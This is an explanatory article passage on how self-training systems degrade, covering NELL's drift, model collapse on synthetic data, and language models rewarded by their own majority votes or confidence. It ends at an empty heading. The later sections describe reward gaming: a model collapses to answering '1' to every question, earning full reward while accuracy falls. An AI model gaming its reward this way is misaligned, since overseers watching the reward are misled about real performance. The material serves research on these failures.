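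The builders of YAGO, another knowledge base, worked on its rules from the start. They extracted facts mainly from Wikipedia's categories and fact boxes, which are much cleaner than ordinary web text. Weikum and colleagues report that a person can define hundreds of properties and constraints with modest effort, and that these definitions then keep many millions of statements clean. YAGO did not have to learn from its own mistaken output as NELL did, so its success is weak evidence about drift, but it suggests that an hour spent on a type check may help more than an hour spent on single facts.

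### The errors that remained

Seven years of feedback did not remove some of NELL's simplest errors. In 2018, NELL still classified "cloud layer" as a sports position because it ends in "layer". A visitor who flags "cloud layer" corrects that phrase and gives the classifier one negative example. One example may not be enough to remove the mistaken rule about "layer", especially when a phrase like "defence layer" does name a position.

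Most of the knowledge base also remained uncertain. In July 2017, only 3.81 million of its roughly 117 million beliefs, about 3 per cent, were high-confidence. The threshold for high confidence was about the same as the one for promotion in 2010. The rest were not necessarily false, and many were candidates with little evidence behind them. But the often-quoted total of 120 million beliefs greatly overstates how much NELL had learned.

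NELL had completed 1,064 rounds by 10 July 2017. The version of its beliefs on Hugging Face, a website that hosts data sets and models, comes from round 1,115. NELL had been completing about five rounds a month, so it probably reached that round around mid-2018. On 20 February 2019, a member of Carnegie Mellon University's discussion group for NELL asked about an outage, and on 6 March another member reported that the server had been down for some time.

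## Language models trained on their own text

NELL's false beliefs were separate entries that a person could find and delete, but a language model that trains on its own text can get worse even if every sentence it has produced is true. In the simplest form of model collapse, each new model learns from a limited sample of what the previous one could have produced, which tends to miss rare things.

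### How sampling loses rare words

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million words that people wrote, generates another million words with it, trains a second model on those alone, and so on. Suppose also that each model produces every word with a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. A word that occurs once in the original will occur once in the next text on average, but the chance that it doesn't occur at all is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't occur, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. The word might instead occur two or three times, but later models could still lose it.

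Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word lasts. If it occurs λ times in the original text, the chance that it is still present after k generations is very nearly

1 − exp(−λ × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k + 1) = 1 − exp(−g(k))

The number g(k) shrinks roughly as 2/k, so a word that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long.

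| Occurrences in the original | Still present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same calculation applies to a fact that only ten pages state, or a phrase that only a few writers use. A larger corpus protects such a fact only if it contains more copies of it. Unlike the perfect copier, real language models give some probability to word combinations that are absent from their training text, so a rare phrase seldom vanishes completely, but they also introduce errors of their own.

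### The Gaussian case

The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows the same loss in a measure of spread. We draw M numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw M numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly too low on average:

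expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) × old variance

With M = 100, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance, so about 37 per cent of the original variance (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. With M = 10,000, 99 per cent is left after the same number of generations.

When the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value, the standard deviation falls to about 60 per cent, which affects the edges of the curve much more than the middle. If the mean stays the same, values more than three original standard deviations from it go from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. The share of values within one original standard deviation rises from 68 to 90 per cent, so someone who checked only typical outputs would think the model had become more reliable.

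Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance of every chain still goes to zero. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together multiply the variance by 0.75. A few chains with a huge variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. With M = 100 and the corrected estimate, a typical chain has about 36 per cent of its original variance after 100 generations. With maximum likelihood, the average is 37 per cent and a typical chain has about 13 per cent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single chain, since a developer trains only one series of models.

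The mean also wanders, because each generation adds its own sampling error to the error from earlier generations. With the corrected estimate and M = 100, the mean is typically about one original standard deviation from its starting point after 100 generations.

Suresh and colleagues found that the spread takes roughly M generations to collapse, which is a long time for any realistic amount of data, but their result assumes nearly ideal fitting. In a similar toy example, *ForTIFAI* (2025) added random noise to the estimates, and the curve lost its tails much faster.

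### The experiment that started the debate

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

The researchers used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model, which was already trained, by training it further on the articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new data set of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They produced nine generations of synthetic data this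 way and repeated the whole experiment five times.

Performance was measured by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on synthetic text alone, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, but they still predicted Wikipedia much better than the model had before any fine-tuning.

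In a second version, every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues plot average perplexities between about 32 and 42 for this version, which they call a minor loss. The small amount of original data seems to have helped a great deal, but these models also went through their data ten times instead of five, so it may not account for the whole difference.

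Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as the sampling theory predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues describe as errors that had built up over the generations. In one example, the first model continues a passage about medieval church towers with implausible but readable text on church architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

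The experiment is not a clean test of sampling loss because Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search discards unlikely wording by design, even if the model has retained it. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were causing the damage and penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

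### Replacing data or accumulating it

Developers usually keep older web data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two kinds of chains of models, one in which each generation's text replaces the previous data and one in which the data accumulate.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model learns from labels that earlier models have produced, with fresh noise added. The expected error of model n on real data, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

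if data replace each other: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

if data accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

In the first case, each model keeps its predecessor's error and new noise adds the same amount every generation, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. In the second case, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the weights only 1/i as much as the first batch's did. Because the error is a squared distance, the i-th batch adds only 1/i² as much error as the first.

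The total of these additions is bounded. Each term 1/i² after the first is smaller than 1/(i − 1) − 1/i, and the sum of those differences, (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, cancels to 1. Adding the first term, which is also 1, shows that the sum of 1/i² stays below 2. Its limit is π²/6, or about 1.64.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a chain that trains on as much data as the accumulating one but takes all of it from the latest model. Its error grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which rises slowly but without limit. The table gives errors as multiples of the first model's error.

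| Generation | Latest data only | Latest data only, growing amount | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

In this model, a larger data set helps, but the error stays bounded because the old data is kept. Even then, synthetic data doesn't replace new information. Ten batches of real examples would have reduced the error to about a tenth of its original size if T is much larger than d, while one real batch and nine synthetic ones raise it to 1.55 times the original.

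For their language-model runs, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. They trained a new model from scratch in each generation. The table gives the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, all data so far | Generation 4, latest data only | Generation 10, latest data only |
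|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

The first model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 over ten generations when it trained only on the latest data, and fell slightly when the data accumulated. The improvement may come from the extra training steps on a larger data set. A larger set of purely synthetic stories gave a loss of 2.18 in generation 4, so quantity alone did not prevent the deterioration. The second row shows results at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The loss there became enormous without the old data.

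These runs are good evidence about average error over a few generations but weak evidence about rare facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the "real" stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the stories contained little rare material to lose. Average loss can also stay low while a model loses rare cases, because those cases contribute little to the average. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw signs of this in a separate experiment on face images. Even when data accumulated, the generated faces kept the main differences between people but stopped including details such as glasses.

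Later theory supports the idea that the origin of the data matters more than whether a machine produced it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training set as the standard remedy for collapse.

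### When synthetic data are wrong in the same way

Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed that every generation adds new random noise, which partly averages out. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, considered synthetic data that follow a consistently wrong rule. They also used linear regression, and for a large number of examples n their result is approximately

error = σ²d/n + p²c²

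Here p is the share of training data that is synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the true ones on average. The first term shrinks as the data set grows, but the second doesn't, because extra examples with the same mistake don't correct it. The table uses invented values (σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1).

| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
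|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can lead to collapse. In the table, 1 per cent stops further progress only after the error has fallen to one ten-thousandth. They use "collapse" to mean that more data no longer help, which is a much milder failure than producing text about jackrabbits with blue tails.

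Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on simple stories and varied the share that was synthetic. Moderate shares slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the synthetic stories were of high quality and it did not clearly stop in these runs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops falling, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In a chain with accumulating data, error can stop falling without growing indefinitely. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, loss of variety, loss of rare cases, and the appearance of material unlike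 anything in the original data.

They also examined the proof by Shumailov and colleagues that repeatedly fitted bell curves move ever further from the original. The variance does collapse in that proof, but the distance grows because the mean wanders. In an earlier version of the language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this would count as collapse under some definitions but not others.

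Schaeffer, a co-author of the paper on accumulating data, and his colleagues consider a catastrophic rise in average error unlikely as long as developers keep real data and improve their filtering. They calculate that a perfect copier working with all public text would take trillions of generations to reach total collapse, where only one output is left. Rare facts can disappear far sooner. With the same copier, a fact that occurs ten times has only an 18 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations, whatever the size of the corpus. Schaeffer and his colleagues expect models to lose rare cases, but say that nobody knows how many or how quickly. The earlier *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory in which a model can "un-learn" a skill when synthetic data no longer contain the rare examples that the skill depends on.

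### Experiments from 2026

Theory predicts a slow decline, but several experiments had found severe repetition within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one kind of rapid decline to an unintended effect of fixing the random seed. Text generators use random numbers to pick each token, and researchers often fix the seed, the random-number generator's starting value, so that others can repeat their work. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a fixed seed can give every text in a batch the same random draws at the same position.

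Some tokens then win the draw in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the tokens more probable, so if the next generation reuses the same draws, the same tokens win by a larger margin. Liu and Han separated the effects of training on the texts and reusing the draws in StableLM-2-1.6B over three generations. They measured repetition by the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

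| Same draws for all texts | Same draws in every generation | Unique sequences after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% |

Only the combination caused the rapid loss of variety. By the third generation, a single phrase appeared in every text. Liu and Han then gave each text its own random draws. The same trained model recovered most of its variety, but the phrase still opened 46 per cent of its texts because the accident had changed the model itself.

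Removing the accident did not make training on synthetic text safe. Liu and Han tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Five got worse slowly, and three became incoherent within three generations. One of the three, Granite-3.3-2B, produced jumbled words and then strings of brackets and punctuation. Its share of unique sequences stayed near 100 per cent because nonsense can be very varied, so that measure did not reveal the problem, but perplexity did.

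Liu and Han ran most of their chains only once and audited one published experiment by other researchers. In one round of that experiment's released data, three quarters of the texts appeared between 54 and 60 times each, which is consistent with the accident. It is unknown how many other reports of rapid collapse have the same cause. *SIGMA* (2026) followed self-training for 50 generations and found that the output narrowed mildly but steadily when each generation restarted from the same base model. This is closer to what sampling theory predicts.

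None of these experiments checked whether the models' statements were true. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a single wrong date barely changes it. *SynthSentry* (2026), which is about detecting synthetic text in training data, cites earlier evidence that language models trained on their own output can stay fluent while becoming less accurate. If so, readable text is a poor sign that a model has kept its facts. The sampling results suggest that models lose the rarest facts first, but average error can't confirm this.

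### Collapse compared with semantic drift

Model collapse can happen without any false items. If every sentence in the first corpus is true and each generation copies a random selection of them, the last corpus will also contain only true sentences, but far fewer distinct ones. Semantic drift requires the system to confidently accept at least one wrong item, such as California in a list of cities. The system then adds more items of the wrong kind to the list, whereas a collapsing model's output narrows towards what is common.

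| | Semantic drift | Model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An accepted wrong item | A rare item missing from a sample |
| Usual result | The boundary moves | The range narrows |
| More data in each round | Can supply more wrong matches | Slows the loss |
| Taking only the most confident output | Usually reduces errors | Speeds up the loss |
| Keeping all earlier data | Slows the change | Can limit the average error |

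The last two rows matter most for choosing a remedy. NELL promoted only its best-supported candidates, which kept out many errors. But a language model that trains only on its most probable text loses rare material much faster, as the low-temperature runs on TinyStories showed. NELL also kept its old beliefs, much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend keeping old training data, but its precision still fell. Accumulation works in their proof because each generation's errors are random, whereas a pattern like "live in X" produces errors closer to the consistently wrong labels that Dohmatob and colleagues studied.

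The two processes also share some failures. The original human data lose influence, whether they are 15 seeds or a library of articles. The system's own signals can look healthy throughout, as NELL's pattern counts did for card games and the count of unique sequences did for Granite. An accident can also become permanent if training keeps reinforcing it. Liu and Han's repeated phrase began by chance, but once the same draws returned in every generation, it spread much as "cookies" had spread through NELL's baked goods.

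Averages can also hide both problems. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in a store of notes that an AI agent writes for itself. In one setting, only 3.6 per cent of 220 runs ended between two opposite extremes, so the average described almost none of them.

In a real language model, collapse could also lead to drift. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model too simple for its data will assign some probability to things that never occur. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for example, predicts many values in the empty space between them. Similarly, a language model that has lost the name of a small town's mayor may complete a sentence about the mayor with a more common name. The next model would then train on that fluent but false sentence. The long tail of strange text in the *Nature* experiment shows that later models produce new errors, but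 nobody in these experiments tracked individual facts to measure how often a false one replaced a lost one.

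## Language models trained on answers they judged themselves

False statements enter a model's training data more directly when the model judges its own answers and trains on the ones it accepts. Researchers can also count the wrong labels more easily, because they can use maths problems whose answers they know but hide from the model.

Some methods train a model on its own reasoning without taking this risk. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman et al., 2022), a model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers and trains on the reasoning that reaches the right one. When the model fails a problem, it can also be shown the answer and write reasoning that leads there, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The reasoning may be faulty, but the final answer is known to be correct, which is not the case when a model trains on a majority vote.

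### Training on a majority vote

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 solutions to each question, choosing its words partly at random so that the solutions differed. Their program extracted the final answer from each solution and used the most common answer as the pseudo-label. It then gave each of 32 solutions a reward of 1 if its answer matched the pseudo-label and 0 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning made solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. When the program returned to the question later, it took a new pseudo-label from the updated model's solutions.

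The size of each adjustment depends on the other solutions to the same question:

adjustment = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 8 of the 32 solutions match the label, those 8 each get about +1.7 and the other 24 each get about −0.6. If all 32 match, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Whether the vote helps depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model answers it nine times, independently, with a chance p of being right each time. The majority is right if at least five answers are:

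P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine.

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 9 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |

Counting more answers in the vote makes the label more reliable if the model is usually right about the question, and less reliable if it is usually wrong.

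Training then strengthens whichever answer already leads. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked this out exactly for three votes. A right answer earns the reward unless both other votes are wrong, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong answer's chance is 1 − p². If p is 0.6, right answers earn the reward 84 per cent of the time and wrong ones 64 per cent. The difference is 2p − 1, and the average push towards the right answer is

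F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below one half. The push weakens as the model converges on one answer.

Training a model to give its most common answer can raise its accuracy even if it learns nothing new. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on each of 70 questions and 40 per cent of the time on each of 30 others, for an average of 54 per cent. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, although it now gets 30 questions wrong every time. If there are instead 30 questions in the first group and 70 in the second, the same training lowers its accuracy from 46 to 30 per cent.

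### What the early gains consist of

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from four public tests, without the answers, then scored them on the same questions. AIME and AMC are American mathematics contests, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

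| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The simple account above can't explain gains this large. If the smallest model had only learned to repeat its original majority answers, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of its original vote, but on AMC it was more than 20 points higher. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, since the labels improve as the model does.

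Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the model solved only 26 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36 per cent of those of medium difficulty, which a lack of knowledge does not easily explain. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the program cut solutions off at 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71 per cent were correct.

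Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, measured this effect directly using a different reward, self-certainty, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. They then checked Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the MATH-500 problems, once taking format into account and once ignoring it.

| Training steps | Right answers | Right answers in the requested format |
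|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The official score counts only the last column, so it rose over the first 20 steps even though the model solved no more problems. Other gains may have even less to do with the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites reports that models have improved when trained with spurious rewards, or because test questions had leaked into their earlier training. An early rise in the score is therefore weak evidence that a model judges its own answers well.

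Zuo and colleagues also found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37 per cent of its pseudo-labels were right, but 92 per cent of its rewards were. For example, if the right answer is 12, and ten solutions give 7 twice, 12 once and seven other wrong numbers once each, the vote picks 7. The seven other wrong answers correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

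Zuo and colleagues argue that such rewards are a reliable basis for training. The rewards do discourage many wrong answers, but in this example only the two solutions with the answer 7 become more probable. High reward accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model is becoming more likely to give the right answer.

### What happens in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three collections of competition problems and tested it on contests that were not in those collections. Accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level with each collection. With two of them, the peak matched the one the same model reached when trained on the true answers.

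The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on the true answers eventually reached, then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model gave the answer 1 to every question, along with scraps of unrelated text. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

The collapsed model met its training goal perfectly, because a model that always answers 1 produces solutions that always agree, and each one earns the full reward. The average reward jumped just as true accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

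Shafayat and colleagues also ran an experiment close to one that NELL's builders never did. They had the original model vote once on every question, stored the results and used them as labels throughout training. These labels included all of the original model's mistakes, but later mistakes could not change them. Training stayed stable and reached an accuracy comparable to that of the repeated vote. The damage therefore came from letting a changing model rewrite the labels, since wrong labels alone did not cause a collapse in this run. In the small model of compounding errors, storing the labels sets b to zero.

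Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. The model's solutions to these problems soon agreed with one another about 90 per cent of the time, which left little for training to change. Shafayat and colleagues note that a longer run might still collapse.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tuned five kinds of self-made reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to test whether better settings would solve the problem. Performance rose and then fell in nearly every run, and the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The kind of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to answers that were far too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty about each token led to repetitive text, because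 a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

The models of Zhang and colleagues declined much sooner. The table gives their MATH-500 scores when the reward was self-certainty.

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

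Four of the five finished below their starting point. Results also depend on the test. With a reward for low uncertainty about each token, Qwen3-4B rose from 59 to 79 per cent on MATH-500 over the same 80 steps, but fell from 50 to 31 per cent on the harder AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues blame overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which models use when rechecking their work, became rarer during training.

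Training for the exception in the last row may have stopped too early to show a collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that the same mathematics model collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty as the reward. It remained stable with majority voting, but every other model in that study failed under prolonged training. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that every method without true answers eventually collapsed, and that Llama 3.1 8B got worse from the start.

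The most encouraging recent result is in *MM-Zero* (2026), which describes a model that learns to reason about images. The model's average score rose from 50.7 per cent to 54.1 per cent after three rounds of self-training, and to 56.6 per cent after five. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

A model that collapses in mathematics doesn't always get worse at other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed on maths problems. Models trained on majority votes scored about the same as before on code and general knowledge, while models trained on their own confidence got worse at these too. The tests didn't measure safety, so they can't show whether training on its own judgments also makes a model more willing to help with dangerous requests.

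### When the model also writes the questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the human-written questions as well. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the Challenger's main reward is

1 − 2 × |share of answers that match the majority − ½|

This is highest when half of the answers agree, which steers the Challenger towards problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common answer, and the Solver trains on them with that answer as the label.

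NELL promoted only the candidates with the strongest support. R-Zero instead discards the problems on which the Solver's answers agree most, because the Solver would learn little from them. The Solver therefore trains on problems where the vote among its answers is much less reliable.

Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini check 500 pseudo-labels in each round. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 42.6 on their maths tests before training. In the last two columns, a single model plays both roles.

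| Round | Maths score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Maths score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The score rose until the third round, when about half of the labels were wrong, and fell in the fourth. When one model filled both roles, the labels were worse in every round and the score fell after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it has written itself.

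The exact share of correct labels is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and judged 79, 69 and 63 per cent of the labels correct. Both judges found a decline, and *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar one, from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds, in a system that trains on questions about images.

Harder material and inherited mistakes could both be responsible for the 16-point fall in R-Zero's label accuracy, as with NELL's declining precision. Huang and colleagues partly separated the two by testing the same fixed models on the problems from each round. The Solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of first-round problems correctly but only 47 per cent of third-round ones. The original model, before any training, fell only from 48 to 44 per cent. The problems therefore got harder, but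 these tests don't show whether that explains the whole fall in label accuracy.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why the score eventually dropped, either. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49 per cent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the main cause, and suggest a loss of variety from training only on synthetic data. Their comparison rules out a single share of wrong labels at which every model starts to decline. However, a larger model may tolerate more errors, and measuring the harm from those errors would require a run with corrected labels.

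### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such results in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025). They call it sharpening, in which a model concentrates its probability on answers it already rates highly. He and colleagues worked out the mathematics for majority voting. If training took full advantage of the reward in each round, the odds of the leading answer would change by a constant factor:

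new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. In this invented example, the leading answer is wrong and its odds double each round.

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

A five-point lead at the start decides which answer wins. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 100 per cent if that answer wins every vote and each step makes it more probable. Each step of real training moves the probability only part of the way, but in the same direction.

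To check this on real problems, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's answer changed between right and wrong.

Another experiment shows that training on wrong labels can still help. It used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet the model did better on AIME and AMC. Training had made it give its preferred answer more consistently in general, which helped on other questions where that answer was correct.

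### Why every question gets the same answer

Sharpening should leave different questions with different answers, so it can't explain a model that answers 1 to everything. The size of the training set may help explain it. When He et al. ran 600 training steps on sets of different sizes, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell.

Ding's explanation is that all the questions share the same network. Some of the network's numbers affect one question much more than others, but some move every answer in the same direction, for example by making "1" more likely everywhere. For N questions with two answers each, the log-odds of question i change at a rate proportional to

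F(i) ÷ N + λ² × (average of F over all questions)

F is the push from the three-vote example, and λ measures how strongly the shared part affects each question. The first term is sharpening, which slows as N grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't slow, because the pushes from all the questions add up in the shared part.

If half of the questions lean each way, the average push is zero. A small chance imbalance will grow, however, as long as most questions are undecided, with each answer between about 21 and 79 per cent likely. With few questions, each one settles before the imbalance becomes large. With many, the imbalance has time to flip the minority. Ding estimates that this happens above roughly

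N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If δ is 0.01, λ is 0.1 and each leading answer begins at 62 per cent, the limit is about 900 questions. Doubling λ reduces it to about 220.

Ding tested the idea on a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small network, but the theory predicted which runs would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicted collapse.

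### Checking an answer and producing one

A model can learn from its own judgment only if it is better at picking a right answer than at producing one. Shafayat and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap, which they take from *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Song and colleagues. The gap is the accuracy of the answer a model picks from several attempts, minus the average accuracy of a single attempt.

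In the nine-vote example, the gap is +13 points for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and −13 points for one that is right 40 per cent of the time. The gap also shrinks as the model trains on majority answers. Once all nine attempts agree, the majority answer is the same as the first attempt, so the model can learn nothing more from the vote.

Checking answers by a different method from the one used to produce them can keep the gap open. He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a correct combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. They had a model solve the puzzles and then judge each solution in response to a separate instruction. The share of correct judgments dipped after about 200 steps, as the model found wrong solutions that passed its own checks, but it then recovered while the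 number of correctly solved puzzles kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B, already trained to follow instructions, improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

The untuned version of that model improved with only one of the two checking instructions the researchers tried, so even when answers are easy to check, improvement also depends on the model carrying out the check properly. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, since few questions outside mathematics and programming have answers that simple arithmetic can confirm.

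### How close the parallel with NELL is

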